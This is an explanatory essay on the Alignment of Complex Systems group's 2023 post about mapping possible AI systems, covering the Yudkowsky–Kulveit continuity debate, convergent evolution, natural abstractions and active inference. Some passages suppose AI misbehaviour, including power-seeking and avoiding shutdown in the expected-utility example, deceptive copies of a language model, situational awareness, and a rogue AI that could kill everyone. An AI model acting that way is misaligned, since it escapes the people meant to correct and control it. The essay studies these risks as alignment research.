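# "The space of systems and the space of maps": how a 2023 post describes reasoning about future AI

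## The problem of studying AI that does not exist yet, and the group that took it up

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Some study models already in use, but a large part of the field concerns systems that nobody has built, because the systems that worry researchers most would be far more capable than any in use. For example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, set out to address a version of the problem for "full-blown superintelligences".

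Adam Shimi's *On Solving Problems Before They Appear* likens the task to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. A doctor in that position has no patients to examine and no way to test a drug, and can only use knowledge of other diseases and guess which of them the new one will resemble. Alignment researchers similarly reason about future AI with theories made for other subjects, such as decision theory, which began as an idealised account of a human being choosing between options, and evolutionary theory, which began as an account of living things. The reliability of their conclusions depends on how well these theories fit AI systems that nobody can inspect yet.

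On 22 March 2023 the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS), at Charles University in Prague, published a short post about this problem. *The space of systems and the space of maps* distinguishes the intelligent systems that could exist from the theories, descriptions and methods people use to think about them. The ideas came from Jan Kulveit, Nora Ammann and Clem von Stengel, and in part from an older project at Oxford. Rose Hadshar did most of the writing.

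### Maps, territories and stances

The vocabulary of map and territory is old. CTPwiki's *Maps*, a page about diagrams of generative AI, mentions Alfred Korzybski's warning against confusing the two. The territory is reality, and the map is somebody's representation of it. Two very different maps of the same territory can both be good. A road map, for example, works for a driver but not for a farmer, because it leaves out the soil and the rainfall.

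ACS uses "map" for any way of thinking about an intelligent system or group of systems, such as a mathematical theory or an ethnographic study of how a particular community lives. Kulveit and colleagues worried that readers would reduce the idea to "yeah, there is this map and territory distinction". People usually draw that distinction about a territory they can check the map against. Future AI does not exist yet, so nobody can check a map against it, and the available maps were all made for other systems.

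The American philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways of predicting what a thing will do, which make a useful first set of maps. The physical stance relies on the thing's composition and the laws of physics, as when someone works out how long a dropped stone will take to reach the ground. The design stance relies on what the thing is for, assuming it works. Anyone can predict that an alarm clock set for seven will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or a chip. The intentional stance involves attributing beliefs and desires to the thing. In Filan's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, a podcast interview of May 2024, Kulveit gives the example of a cat chasing a mouse. That short description lets a listener predict much of what the cat will do next, whereas a physical description of the same cat would be enormously long.

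Kulveit uses this contrast to define an agent as a system whose behaviour one can describe briefly and well by attributing beliefs and goals to it. The cat easily fits this definition. One can also say that a stone wants to reach the ground, but this adds nothing to what the law of gravity already predicts.

Defining agency by the economy of a description makes it a matter of degree, since descriptions can be more or less short and more or less accurate. Agency in this sense does not depend on what the system is made of, and calling a system an agent does not imply that it is conscious. A company can be an agent if "the company wants to enter the Indian market" predicts its conduct better than an inventory of its staff and buildings would. The definition depends to some extent on the person describing the system, because a description that is good enough for one purpose may be too crude for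 another. That drawback is acceptable for a group that wants to discuss cats, companies and future AI in one vocabulary.

The company's employees are agents too. A *superagent* is an agent that consists of other agents, and a *subagent* is one of the agents within it. The terms are relative, so a sales department is a subagent of the firm and a superagent with respect to the people who work in it. ACS uses "hierarchical agency" for cases where both the whole and its parts are usefully described as agents. Kulveit's other examples for Filan were social movements with their members, bodies with their cells, and a single human mind, whose parts may want different things. A part is a subagent only if it is usefully described as an agent, so the firm's office building is not one.

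### ACS and the alignment interface

Kulveit was a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that worked on existential risk and the long-term future, and founded ACS after leaving. When the group announced itself in 2022, its core was Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak, with Mihaly Barasz and Gavin Leech as initial collaborators. Its academic home was Charles University's Center for Theoretical Studies, a small institute where statistical physicists and evolutionary biologists work alongside anthropologists and phenomenologists. The founders thought alignment researchers underrated the knowledge in universities, and they wanted easy access to that knowledge. A nonprofit also supported the group, which gave it more freedom over pay and resources.

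Their starting idea was the "alignment interface", the boundary between two systems with different goals. Such boundaries exist between a company and the AI model it trains, between that company and the government that regulates it, and between two rival governments. Each boundary has its own alignment problem, in that one side may act against what the other wants.

Researchers usually pick one interface and set aside the rest of the world. A typical plan is to align the first very powerful AI system with its creators and assume that the system will then sort out everything else, including politics. The plan makes sense if the problems at different interfaces are independent, or nearly so. ACS put substantial probability on the problems interacting strongly, so that a solution at one interface changes the problem at another.

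One of the group's examples was a narrow AI system that is very good at modelling and persuading people. Suppose its owner has aligned it perfectly, so that it does exactly what the owner wants. Someone who studied only the interface between owner and system would consider this a success. But the owner now has new power over voters, customers or foreign officials, which makes the interfaces between the owner and these people more dangerous. ACS expected proposals for AI that does not lie to affect several interfaces too.

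The example shows that coupling can happen, but not how much it matters compared with the difficulty of the single interface between developers and a powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the alignment field, objected on that point as soon as the announcement appeared. The group's position is based on a forecast, which Kulveit described to Filan. A lot of older work, Kulveit said, had relied on the first really powerful AI to settle the remaining conflicts by sheer superiority, but the world did not seem to be on that path. Kulveit expected something closer to an ecosystem, in which people, AI systems and mixtures of the two all hold some real power.

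If the forecast is wrong, much of the case for studying many interfaces fails too, though not all of it. Kulveit also argued that even in the simplest case, with one human and one AI, the human's own wishes conflict with each other. An all-powerful AI system would still have to deal with that conflict.

ACS named three first lines of work:

- **Hierarchical agency:** finding a mathematics for the relations between a superagent and its subagents, as game theory supplies one for agents on the same level.
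- **Alignment with people whose own wishes conflict:** working out what it means to align an AI system with somebody who wants incompatible things, and what the AI might do to that person in the process.
- **Ecosystems of AI services:** asking how to protect human values among many AI systems of varying power and specialisation, none of them strong enough to take over the whole.

The group considered the "multi-multi" programme of Andrew Critch and David Krueger, which concerns many people relying on many AI systems, to be among the closest to its own work. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had asked how technical research might be steered with humanity's survival in mind. The ecosystem project also drew on Eric Drexler's "Comprehensive AI Services", which describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services. Few people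 work in this area. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an undated entry in a survey of alignment research, puts the number of full-time researchers on approaches that look above and below the level of the individual AI at five to ten, and lists Kulveit among them.

### Forerunners of the 2023 post

The idea of a space of possible minds is much older than ACS. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces it to Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". The ACS post refers readers to Yudkowsky's version, from June 2008.

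Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, drew a set of nested regions. A tiny dot contains all human beings. An ellipse around it contains "transhuman" minds, which might be much cleverer than people but would still be recognisable to them as persons. A larger region contains whatever those minds might grow into, and the next contains minds in general, including AI systems that are stranger still. All these regions are inside a wider space of optimisation processes, which also includes natural selection.

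Yudkowsky attached a counting argument to the drawing. Roughly two to the trillionth power minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim that all minds do X fails if even one of them is a counterexample, so it has about two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does X has as many chances to be true. He concluded that people should resist generalising over the whole space and be suspicious of predictions that come from imagining themselves in the machine's place.

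The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it concerns what is possible, while engineers build particular systems by particular methods. A generalisation that fails somewhere in the space may still hold for everything those methods produce. One of the essay's first readers, Phil Goetz, made a narrower complaint. Yudkowsky had noted that animals, plants and bacteria all share an enzyme, and concluded that two AI designs might differ more than a person and a petunia. Goetz agreed that the space is very large but replied that a shared building block proves little about how alike the finished things are. Yudkowsky's moral is also in slight tension with the later hope at ACS of finding maps general enough to hold wherever in the space future AI turns up.

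Kulveit helped make an earlier model that used the space more practically. It places AI systems closer together the more similar they are, and treats AI development as a path through the space, with each step limited by what people can build from their current position in it. Each system gets a score for the harm it is currently doing, from 0 (no bad effects) to 10 (a universe optimised for suffering). The present world scores about 2. Colouring the space by score gives a "risk map". Fog on the map marks the regions that nobody understands, and research clears some of it.

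The model was meant to help people find out where they disagree. One researcher may think that harm rises gradually along the path, and another that it jumps. One may believe that study today can reveal the whole route to very advanced AI, and another that it can reveal only the next few steps. Kulveit's collaborator on the model admitted that it allows for only one important AI system at a time, an odd restriction given where ACS was heading. The model also has a single risk map, which people see more or less clearly. The 2023 post describes a space of maps, so two researchers can differ in the kind of map they hold as well as in how far they see.

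At FHI, Kulveit had also worked with Chris van Merwijk and Ondřej Bajgar on what they called AGI epistemics, the question of how anyone could learn about artificial general intelligence before it arrives. The 2023 post took some of its ideas from this older project.

Nora Ammann, who worked at ACS and co-founded PIBBSS, a fellowship programme for research on intelligence in biological and social systems, contributed a distinction between maps and blueprints. A map describes territory that already exists, while a blueprint is used to create new territory. Science mostly produces maps and engineering mostly produces blueprints. Alignment needs both, because researchers have to describe the people whose wishes count and design a machine that will respect those wishes. Ammann pointed out that the two jobs may need different theories. A theory of ideally rational agents might suit a very advanced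 AI fairly well but describe humans poorly. The 2023 post uses a broader notion of a map that includes blueprints, which is simpler but blurs the difference between describing a future system and deciding what it will be.

Adam Shimi contributed the habit of questioning assumptions. The title phrase of *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) comes from French philosophy and sociology, where it means constantly making explicit the assumptions behind a theory or an experiment. Shimi lists six assumptions that serve most sciences well but that alignment researchers cannot take for granted. They include direct access, which means that researchers can experiment on the thing they study, and iteration, which means that they can safely try again after a failure.

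If nobody can examine very powerful AI today, the natural advice is to wait until somebody can. But if the first serious failure might be the last, researchers can't wait and have to reason without access to such systems. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi compares them with geologists and archaeologists, who cannot visit the past. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty, because geologists and archaeologists can at least study the rocks and ruins the past left behind, and there are no such remains of the future.

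Shimi's remedy was to use many methods and ask where each one works. *No One-Size-Fit-All Epistemic Strategy*, also by Shimi, gives an example from physics. Physicists who need to guess the function behind some data usually guess a simple, well-behaved one, and they are usually right. The same guess would often fail for an advanced machine-learning task or a social process, so the physicists succeed partly because their material is easy.

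Shimi's *Levels of Pluralism* (2022) takes a longer example from the history of chemistry. Nineteenth-century chemists knew that about one gram of hydrogen combines with eight grams of oxygen to make water. An oxygen atom therefore weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom if water is HO, and 16 times as much if it is H₂O. Chemists needed the atomic weights to choose the formula, but they also needed the formula to work out the atomic weights. They solved this by keeping several imperfect systems in use at once, some based on weights and others on volumes or electrolysis, until enough of them agreed by the 1860s. This is a good argument for holding more than one map, but the chemists had real water to test every system against throughout.

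## What the March 2023 post argues

*The space of systems and the space of maps*, the ACS post of 22 March 2023, gives examples of maps that include ethnographies and histories of technology as well as formal theories of agency. It does not argue for any one theory of AI. Hadshar wrote up the ideas, some of which had occurred to only one of Kulveit, Ammann and von Stengel, and others to several of them independently.

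### From one space to the other

The argument begins with the space of possible intelligent systems. This space is much larger than the set of systems that exist now, and nobody has direct access to it.

People obviously lack access to systems that do not exist. ACS makes a weaker version of the same claim about existing systems. People who work with an AI model every day still interpret its behaviour through their past experience, theories and cultural habits. They also often fail to understand how the model's parts produce its overall behaviour. An engineer can print out every number inside a language model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

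Philosophers of science call the influence of theory on observation "theory-ladenness". The mathematician Jonothan Gorard, a co-founder of the Wolfram Physics Project, takes the idea from N. R. Hanson and Thomas Kuhn. Raw sense data pass through many layers of perception and analysis before they count as an observation. Gorard concludes, in a claim discussed in a LessWrong post, that *the territory is isomorphic to an equivalence class of its maps*. Roughly, all the equivalent maps taken together capture the territory's whole structure. ACS needs only the more modest idea that nobody observes an intelligent system without relying on some theory.

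Someone with a bad theory of an existing model can run the model and discover that the theory is wrong, because observations can surprise the observer even when they depend on theory. Nobody can test a theory of a future system this way, because the system does not exist yet.

Kulveit and colleagues then imagine a second space containing all possible maps of the first. A replicable description of how a machine-learning model works and was trained is a map of a single point, the model itself. An ethnography is a map of one community. The theory of evolution covers all evolved creatures, including intelligent ones. An analysis of past trends in technology covers systems that follow similar dynamics. Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, covers a part of the first space that "may or may not include future AI systems".

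In this picture, reasoning about an intelligent system means picking a map from the space of maps and applying it to a region of the space of systems. In much alignment work, researchers take a map made for one region and use it in another, hoping it will fit dangerous future AI. For example, experimenters develop methods on present models and hope they will still work on later ones. Researchers do the same when they use decision theory or the idea of "convergence" from evolutionary biology.

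The post's practical advice is to know which map one is using and where it is likely to fail. This is hard because people stop noticing the assumptions behind a familiar method. In *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, Shimi gives the example of random surveys, which seem like a neutral way to learn about a society but work only if the thing under study does not depend on the fine details of who is connected to whom.

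### Maps that change the territory

ACS calls the picture a simplification and lists several ways reality is messier. The most important is that maps affect which systems people build, because a theory of intelligence can serve as a design. For example, if developers treat expected utility theory as the standard of good decision-making and train their AI systems to choose consistently, the theory will describe those systems better than it would have otherwise. Because that success is partly the developers' own doing, it will be poor evidence about AI that other people build on other principles.

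Kulveit and colleagues considered this strategically important because it means researchers influence the future they are trying to predict, but they did not estimate by how much. Commercial demand and the price of computing power also shape AI systems, and a theory popular only among alignment researchers may have little effect on what companies design.

Maps are also part of the world they describe, since they exist in people's heads, in papers, and in AI systems trained on those papers. The set of existing maps changes over time, as does the set of existing systems, and ACS expected AI to play a big role in both changes.

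The space of systems also looks different on different maps, so calling two systems close or far apart means little until someone specifies the map. For example, if two copies of one language model were trained further, one to be helpful and the other to deceive, they would be close together on a map of architectures but far apart on a map of goals.

### What makes a map good

Alignment researchers need maps that are accurate for systems that do not exist yet, and good enough to help people build those systems safely. ACS names four desirable properties and says there are probably others. A general, or robust, map covers a large part of the space of systems, and a precise map is detailed. An accurate map corresponds well to the systems it is supposed to describe, and a useful one helps people find a path towards a state of the world they want.

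These properties trade off against each other. A very precise map of advanced AI would be wonderful to have, but it is hard to make one that would still apply after a change in how the AI works. Information theory, the mathematics of storing and transmitting signals, applies to an enormous range of systems but is not enough by itself to work out how to reach a good outcome.

The post contains no worked example, so the following one is only an illustration. It applies expected utility theory to a language-model agent, which is a language model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser. In expected utility theory, an agent gives each possible outcome *o* a number U(*o*), its utility, and chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

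EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*),

where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action. Suppose the agent has to book a train journey for its user. A connecting train arrives on time with probability 0.8, and a more expensive direct train with probability 0.95. Let arriving on time be worth 10 and arriving late 0, and subtract 1 for the price of the connecting train and 2 for the price of the direct one. The expected utilities are 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 and 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5, so the theory predicts that the agent will book the direct train.

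The theory applies to investors, chess programs and anything else that chooses consistently enough. Some of this generality is trivial, because someone who picks the utility function after the event can fit any behaviour by giving the highest utility to whatever the agent did.

Its precision depends on numbers it does not supply. The calculation above is exact, but its utilities are invented, and nobody can look up the real ones inside a language model.

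Researchers can run some tests of accuracy on present agents, such as showing an agent the same two trains in the opposite order. If its choice changes, no fixed utility function over journeys explains its choices. But this finding would be about one agent, and a later agent might be more or less consistent.

The theory is useful mainly as a source of warnings. For example, an agent with almost any goal has some reason to acquire money and avoid being switched off, since both help with most goals. But developers also need to know which kinds of training produce which goals, and the theory doesn't help with that. A detailed description of the training process might help, but it might apply to only one model.

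Nobody knows where in the space of systems dangerous AI will appear, so ACS thought it promising to look for maps that cover everywhere it could be. One method is to take an existing map and separate the features specific to its original subject from those that would hold elsewhere. For example, expected utility theory's idea that choices depend on beliefs and goals might apply to AI, but the usual picture of the chooser as one person with one memory might not, because a language model can run as thousands of copies at once.

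Another method is to start from a theory that is already general, falsifiable, and confirmed by experiments. This is partly why the group was excited about active inference. It also seemed useful for the maps to cover humans and human groups, or at least their relations with future AI, because the aim is to align AI with people.

Precise maps are also useful, because a general map leaves out features that depend on particular circumstances, and somebody has to identify those features and fill them in. The last strategy is to combine several maps, which ACS considered to be "at the core of all existing sensible approaches to alignment". That is a sweeping claim, and the post offers no procedure for combining maps that disagree. If one theory predicts catastrophe and another predicts safety, it isn't obvious how to combine them skilfully.

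### Yudkowsky's attack and Kulveit's reply

Kulveit and colleagues claimed that people often disagree about future AI because they are using different maps or talking about different parts of the space of systems. They advised readers to try the model on a real disagreement immediately, but did not do so themselves. A good candidate is the argument below the 2022 announcement of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group. That argument took place nine months before the post and nobody in it mentioned the two spaces, so describing it in those terms is an interpretation from outside the group.

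Yudkowsky called the ACS approach "a simply bad paradigm". He thought the interface between AI developers and one AI was far harder and more lethal than every other interface, and different in kind. He agreed that stopping a lab employee from selling its code to China, for example, was a horrible problem, but he thought solving it took skills that have nothing to do with building an AI that doesn't destroy the world. He thought the same about persuading governments. He suspected that people were turning to these problems because they looked less unsolvable than the technical one, for which nobody had a plan.

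Kulveit addressed what seemed to be the source of these points rather than answering each one. In Kulveit's view, Yudkowsky was thinking in discrete categories: weak AI systems, which won't kill anyone but can't help with alignment, and strong systems, which could help but will kill everyone by default. Kulveit thought reality was mostly continuous. Good oversight would let people notice when things were getting dangerous and slow down, and politics would become very strange well before AI reached its full strength. Even the most powerful AI system would be much weaker than the rest of the world, which would fight back against a takeover. Kulveit found the discrete view great for noticing problems but much less useful for solving them.

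At first this looks like a good case for the ACS claim. Kulveit was describing a difference in maps. In *Continuity Assumptions*, a 13 June 2022 follow-up, Kulveit guessed that such intuitions come more from how people do mathematics than from specific observations, and that clever people can usually reinterpret new observations to fit them. Yudkowsky and Kulveit also had different regions in mind, since Yudkowsky was concerned with a single very capable system and its makers, and Kulveit with a world of many systems and institutions.

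But the difference in regions doesn't explain much of their disagreement, because each of them knew which region the other was talking about. They disagreed about what would happen. Yudkowsky expected the single system to kill everyone before a theory of the wider ecosystem could be of any use.

Another commenter had reacted much as Yudkowsky did, but did not see continuity as a crux, meaning a point on which a change of mind would change the conclusion, and guessed that Yudkowsky didn't either. Kulveit responded with a branching set of further questions, such as whether companies and states will move important parts of their thinking onto AI, and whether it matters to the technical problem if 300 or 30,000 people work on it. Kulveit was not sure that the two of them would end up at the same cruxes.

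Somebody else pointed out that "continuity" covered at least three assumptions: that models which behave very differently are far apart in the space of models, that the rise to very powerful AI will be slow, and that people can build models too weak to threaten humanity's existence but strong enough to help with alignment. A person could accept any of these and reject the rest. In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit granted that people can in principle hold some such beliefs without the others, but found the beliefs strongly correlated in practice. The assumption about distance also depends on the choice of map, as the example of the helpful and deceptive copies of one language model shows.

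The comments on the follow-up give better evidence that the disagreement was not only about continuity. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" lists reasons to expect catastrophe, and Kulveit had picked out thirteen that relied heavily on discontinuity. A commenter restated several of them for a world in which AI improves gradually. In this version, an AI at some level of ability X can kill everyone if nobody has worked out how to control it. At some level Y, people and their AI can carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that removes the danger from other AI projects. Yudkowsky's claim is then that AI reaches X before Y, which could be true even if progress is perfectly smooth.

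Kulveit's answer was to drop pivotal acts and aim for a future in which no single AI can ever kill everyone. The commenter wanted that too but doubted it was realistic. People would need defences against engineered plagues, attacks on nuclear command systems and much else, all ready before an out-of-control AI could strike. They would also have to obey laws and would hesitate to trust their own AI systems, while the rogue AI would have no such constraints.

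By this point the argument was about whether defence can keep up with attack, which two people can dispute while using the same map. So the ACS claim fits the start of the exchange better than the end. The distinction between continuous and discrete thinking helps explain why Yudkowsky and Kulveit engaged so little with each other's arguments at first, but a factual disagreement remained after commenters had translated one view into the other's terms.

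Another defence of the programme argued against studying the developer–AI interface alone, because nobody really knows what the goal of alignment is. The claim leaves this problem out. People might, for instance, approve each small change in their values and end up with values they would find repugnant today. Two people with the same map of the same region could still disagree about the goal.

### Obviousness and the choice between maps

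The 2023 post provoked much less argument. On the forum LessWrong, where Hadshar writes as rosehadshar, it had 38 points and no comments as of March 2025. A post on convergent evolution published five days later had 54 points and nine comments, and "The self-unalignment problem", from April 2023, had 154 points and 24 comments. It is unclear why nobody commented on the post. Readers may have agreed with it or thought it too obvious to discuss.

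Kulveit and colleagues had half expected the second reaction. They hoped the content would seem obvious only once people had seen it. Much of it does follow from the old warning against confusing the map with the territory, which already implies that every map has limits. But the warning does not cover maps that change the territory. It also gives no particular reason to ask where a map was made and whether it still holds elsewhere, which is the question that matters most when the map is decision theory and the territory is a future AI.

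A more serious problem is that the picture offers no way to choose which map to use. A researcher can judge a map's precision and intended coverage from the map alone, but needs the system itself to judge its accuracy. Usefulness depends partly on accuracy, since people who rely on a wrong map can confidently reach wrong conclusions. Two researchers could therefore accept everything in the post and still disagree about whether expected utility theory will describe a superintelligence.

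Preferring general maps only partly solves the problem of reasoning about future AI. A theory that works for bacteria, people, companies and present AI is more likely to work for the next AI system than a theory of one model. But the systems anyone can test are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the space of systems, and a theory may fit all of them only because it rules out so little.

Another answer would be for researchers to write down what each map implies about the next generation of AI, then check which map did best once it arrives. The value of this record depends on the dispute of 2022. If Kulveit is right about continuity, there will be systems in between, such as AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it, and researchers could test the maps on each one, getting a little closer to the dangerous region. In the discrete world that Kulveit attributed to the other side, trends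 and techniques do not carry over from weak systems to strong ones, so a map with a perfect record could still fail at the first dangerous system.

According to one commenter on *Continuity Assumptions*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague with similar views, expected that people could draw some smooth curves of AI progress after the fact. The commenter said they doubted that anyone could identify those curves in advance, or that the curves would be the ones with the most practical impact. If they are right, a researcher who keeps score of predictions would also have to know which ones to score.

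## Maps taken from evolutionary biology and neuroscience, 2023 to 2026

Five days after the post on the two spaces, members of ACS tried one of its strategies, taking a map made for one subject and working out which parts of it hold elsewhere. In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, Kulveit and Hadshar (2023) took the map from evolutionary biology and asked whether the pressures that shaped animals might also shape AI.

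### Sharks, hooves and trees

Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but very similar bodies. Biologists call this convergent evolution, in which organisms with separate origins develop similar features. The shared body shape is an *attractor*, a state towards which both lineages evolved. The *selection pressures* were the laws of hydrodynamics and a hunter's need to swim fast without wasting energy. The *basin* is the range of starting points from which those pressures lead to that shape. An animal in the basin has to hunt fish in a certain way and apparently needs a backbone, since squid are also aquatic predators but look nothing like sharks.

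A feature can be common without being convergent. Many animals have hooves, but Kulveit and Hadshar attribute them all to a common ancestor. The spread of hooves shows that they do animals no great harm, but not that evolution would produce them again from a different start. Visual organs are much better evidence of convergence because they arose independently, possibly hundreds of times. Similarly, if twenty language models with similar designs and training text share a habit, that is weak evidence that a differently built and trained model would develop it.

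Kulveit and Hadshar imagined alien scientists who have digital models of Earth's animals but know nothing of its physics. The aliens could work out a fair amount about water by noticing which shapes recur. People who study intelligence are in a similar position, and a feature that recurs in animals, cultures, economies and software may point to a pressure that will also act on AI.

This way of thinking casts some doubt on familiar arguments about AI risk, many of which assume that any sufficiently intelligent system will end up with coherent goals or seek power. Agency did arise in many animals, but most animals are not strongly agentic, and predicting what one will do requires knowing a lot about its instincts and habits as well as its goals. Kulveit and Hadshar guessed that coherence takes a lot of information processing, which is often not worth the resources it uses. They granted that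 biology is very different from AI, but replied that evolution had searched through control algorithms and ways of processing information as well as body shapes. This reply is weaker for agency than for some other features, because an animal has to get the energy for its brain from food, whereas an AI company can buy more computing power. The pressure that kept animals from being coherent may therefore be much weaker for AI.

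In June 2023, Von Stengel argued that convergent features are themselves contingent on an earlier starting point. People often treat contingency and convergence as opposites, so that a feature either depended on luck or would have arisen anyway. Von Stengel used trees as an example of how the two combine. If a tree is any tall, woody, long-lived plant with a trunk, then trees evolved many times, but only among vascular plants, which have special tissue for carrying water and nutrients. Vascular plants evolved once, some 420 to 430 million years ago.

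Von Stengel calls a feature X contingent on an earlier feature Y when a system would lack X if its ancestors had never had Y. If X is also convergent, it is likely to appear once Y is common and the environment favours X. What X is contingent on depends on how X is defined. For example, if the definition of a tree is narrowed to require a trunk that thickens in a way that forms rings, tree ferns no longer count, and trees are contingent on seed plants rather than on the larger group of vascular plants.

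One reader objected that a single origin is weak evidence of contingency. The first vascular plants may have spread so fast that they left no room for competitors, so they might appear every time if history were rerun. Another reader agreed, but thought the case for contingency was much stronger when an accident had opened the way, as when an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and mammals diversified. That is a fair point, but nobody in the exchange named such an accident for vascular plants, so it doesn't strengthen that example. Von Stengel's better evidence is that nothing like a tall plant existed for about 90% of life's history, which suggests that the step was not easy.

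This idea can be used for prevention. Someone who wanted a world without trees could search for tall woody plants and remove them, but would fail as soon as one went unnoticed. Preventing vascular plants from becoming established would work better. Von Stengel applied the idea to situational awareness, a model's ability to tell whether it is in training or in use and to reason about itself. Von Stengel's preliminary guess was that this ability depends on the system learning from data produced by its own actions. If that is right, developers who kept such feedback out of training would not expect situational awareness to emerge readily.

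### Do minds converge on the same concepts?

In May 2026 Kulveit extended the biological map from bodies to concepts. According to the *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), different learners arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments. All learners are under pressure to compress, because computation uses resources. A physically exact description of an apple has around 10²⁵ variables, but someone who treats the apple as a single object often needs only its position, momentum and a few other variables. Kulveit would therefore expect aliens to have arithmetic and a concept of objects. They would be more likely to share human ideas of money or promises if they had also studied human data.

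The older, more ambitious natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world itself contains natural summaries and that many kinds of mind converge on them. The standard example is the temperature of a gas, which summarises almost everything about the molecules that matters to anything far away. Kulveit accepts the convergence but does not take it as proof that the abstraction exists in the world. The convergence might instead come from something the learners have in common, and disappear when that changes.

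Kulveit's main evidence comes from work on image classifiers by Fort and colleagues. An ordinary classifier can correctly label a picture of an apple, but label it a toaster with high confidence after someone alters it so slightly that a person sees only faint noise. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on copies of each image at several resolutions and required the answers to agree. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the alterations that did fool them made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for example, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. Kulveit concludes that systems that learn from internet pictures converge on human-like visual concepts, but that this depends on a design that keeps judgements stable across scales.

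The same could be true of goodness. Some people believe that Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model from 2024, learned a fairly general concept of good in training. If that concept is natural in the strong sense, people have less to fear from handing decisions to such systems. If it is only convergent within a narrow basin, it may match the human concept in nearly every ordinary case but diverge from it under strong optimisation, as the apple did. Kulveit does not know which is true. One commenter suggested that human ideas of good come from life as a social primate and might mean little to intelligent insects. Language models learn from text that social primates wrote, though they are not social primates themselves.

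Several commenters found the distinction between natural and convergent abstractions unclear. One argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to save time and space, are close to universal, so it is hard to see how abstractions shared by all learners under those pressures would differ from features of the world. Another drew the distinction more sharply, suggesting that only natural abstractions require one objectively right set of dimensions for comparing things. Whether things form a cluster depends on the dimensions chosen, and colours that are close together in one colour system can be far apart in another. A third replied that information theory avoids the need to choose dimensions, and they did not settle the matter.

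The two hypotheses predict different experimental results. If researchers change a learner's design or objective, a natural abstraction should survive, but a merely convergent one may not. The classifiers seem to support Kulveit, though a defender of natural abstractions could answer that the ordinary classifier had not yet learned the natural concept of an apple. That defence would be much less reassuring if the concept were goodness, because people would have to find out whether an AI had finished learning it.

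### Active inference

The post's other strategy was to start from a theory that is already general. ACS chose active inference, which began in neuroscience with Karl Friston and others.

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and the signals that travel inwards are mainly the errors in those predictions. This reverses much of the older picture of perception, in which signals enter through the eyes and the brain turns them into more and more abstract representations. Active inference adds that the same machinery produces action. Someone who predicts holding a cup of tea, and is not holding one, can remove the error by giving up the prediction or by picking up the cup. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (2024) describes such an agent as choosing its actions by assuming that its goals were achieved and inferring what it would most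 probably have done.

The quantity that the agent reduces is called variational free energy:

F = Σ q(*s*) ln [q(*s*) / p(*o*, *s*)] = D[q(*s*) ‖ p(*s* | *o*)] − ln p(*o*).

Here *o* is the agent's sensory observation, *s* is the hidden state of the world, p is the agent's model of how the two are related, and q(*s*) is its current belief about the state. The sum runs over the possible states. The term D measures how far the belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give, and is zero when they match. The last term, −ln p(*o*), is large when the observation was unlikely under the agent's model. The agent can lower F by improving its belief, which is perception, or by acting so that it observes something it expected.

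Body temperature makes a simple case. Let *o* be the reading from the body's sensors, *m* the brain's best guess at the true temperature, and 37 °C the temperature it expects in advance. If the sensors' error and the advance expectation both have a spread of one degree, then F, leaving out a constant, comes to

½(*o* − *m*)² + ½(*m* − 37)².

Suppose the reading is 35. The best guess is then 36, halfway between the reading and the expected 37. This makes F ½ + ½ = 1, the lowest value possible for that reading. But if the person puts on a coat and warms up until the reading is 37, the best guess becomes 37 and F falls to 0.

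An ordinary learner could also lower F by changing what it expects. After enough readings of 35, it would expect 35, and F would fall to 0 while the person stayed dangerously cold. The theory prevents this with a "fixed prior", an expectation that experience cannot change. Kulveit told Filan that the name was an unfortunate choice, but a fixed prior gives the system something like a want. Kulveit guesses that evolution fixed a few such expectations and that people learn the rest around them, such as the belief that they will be wearing a jacket when they go out in the cold.

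Kulveit supports the theory with reservations. In the same interview, Kulveit called the claim about perception fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists and the claim about action more disputed. Friston and others have since tried to extend the theory to all living things and ground it in physics, and Kulveit was unsure whether that was too ambitious. The mathematics is also unfinished. Kulveit compared it to quantum mechanics in the 1920s, when physicists were unsure which formulations were equivalent. The comparison is generous, because quantum mechanics was already predicting measurements that nobody could otherwise explain. Kulveit also accepted that the equations can be read as a form of reinforcement learning, the theory of learning from rewards, and described the preference for active inference as partly aesthetic.

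### Language models and the missing loop

ACS first applied the theory to language models in April 2023, in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*. Many alignment researchers then thought of a language model as a "simulator", which can play any of the characters in its training text. Kulveit and Hadshar treated this idea and predictive processing as overlapping maps made for different systems, and wrote a table translating between them. For example, a simulator corresponds to a generative model, and the next word of training text corresponds to a sensory input. Janus, who had proposed the simulator idea, accepted the translation and had since merged the two maps, so in this case comparing maps worked as hoped in the 2023 post.

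The maps differ on whether a language model acts on the world. People who used the simulator idea generally assumed that it does not. *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argued that it does, because people publish its text, carry out its plans and pick up its ideas, and other software uses its output. The real difference from an animal is that the model hardly ever learns from the results. A person who moves a hand sees it move at once, but developers at the time trained a new model about once a year, and the effects of the old one mostly did not feed into that training.

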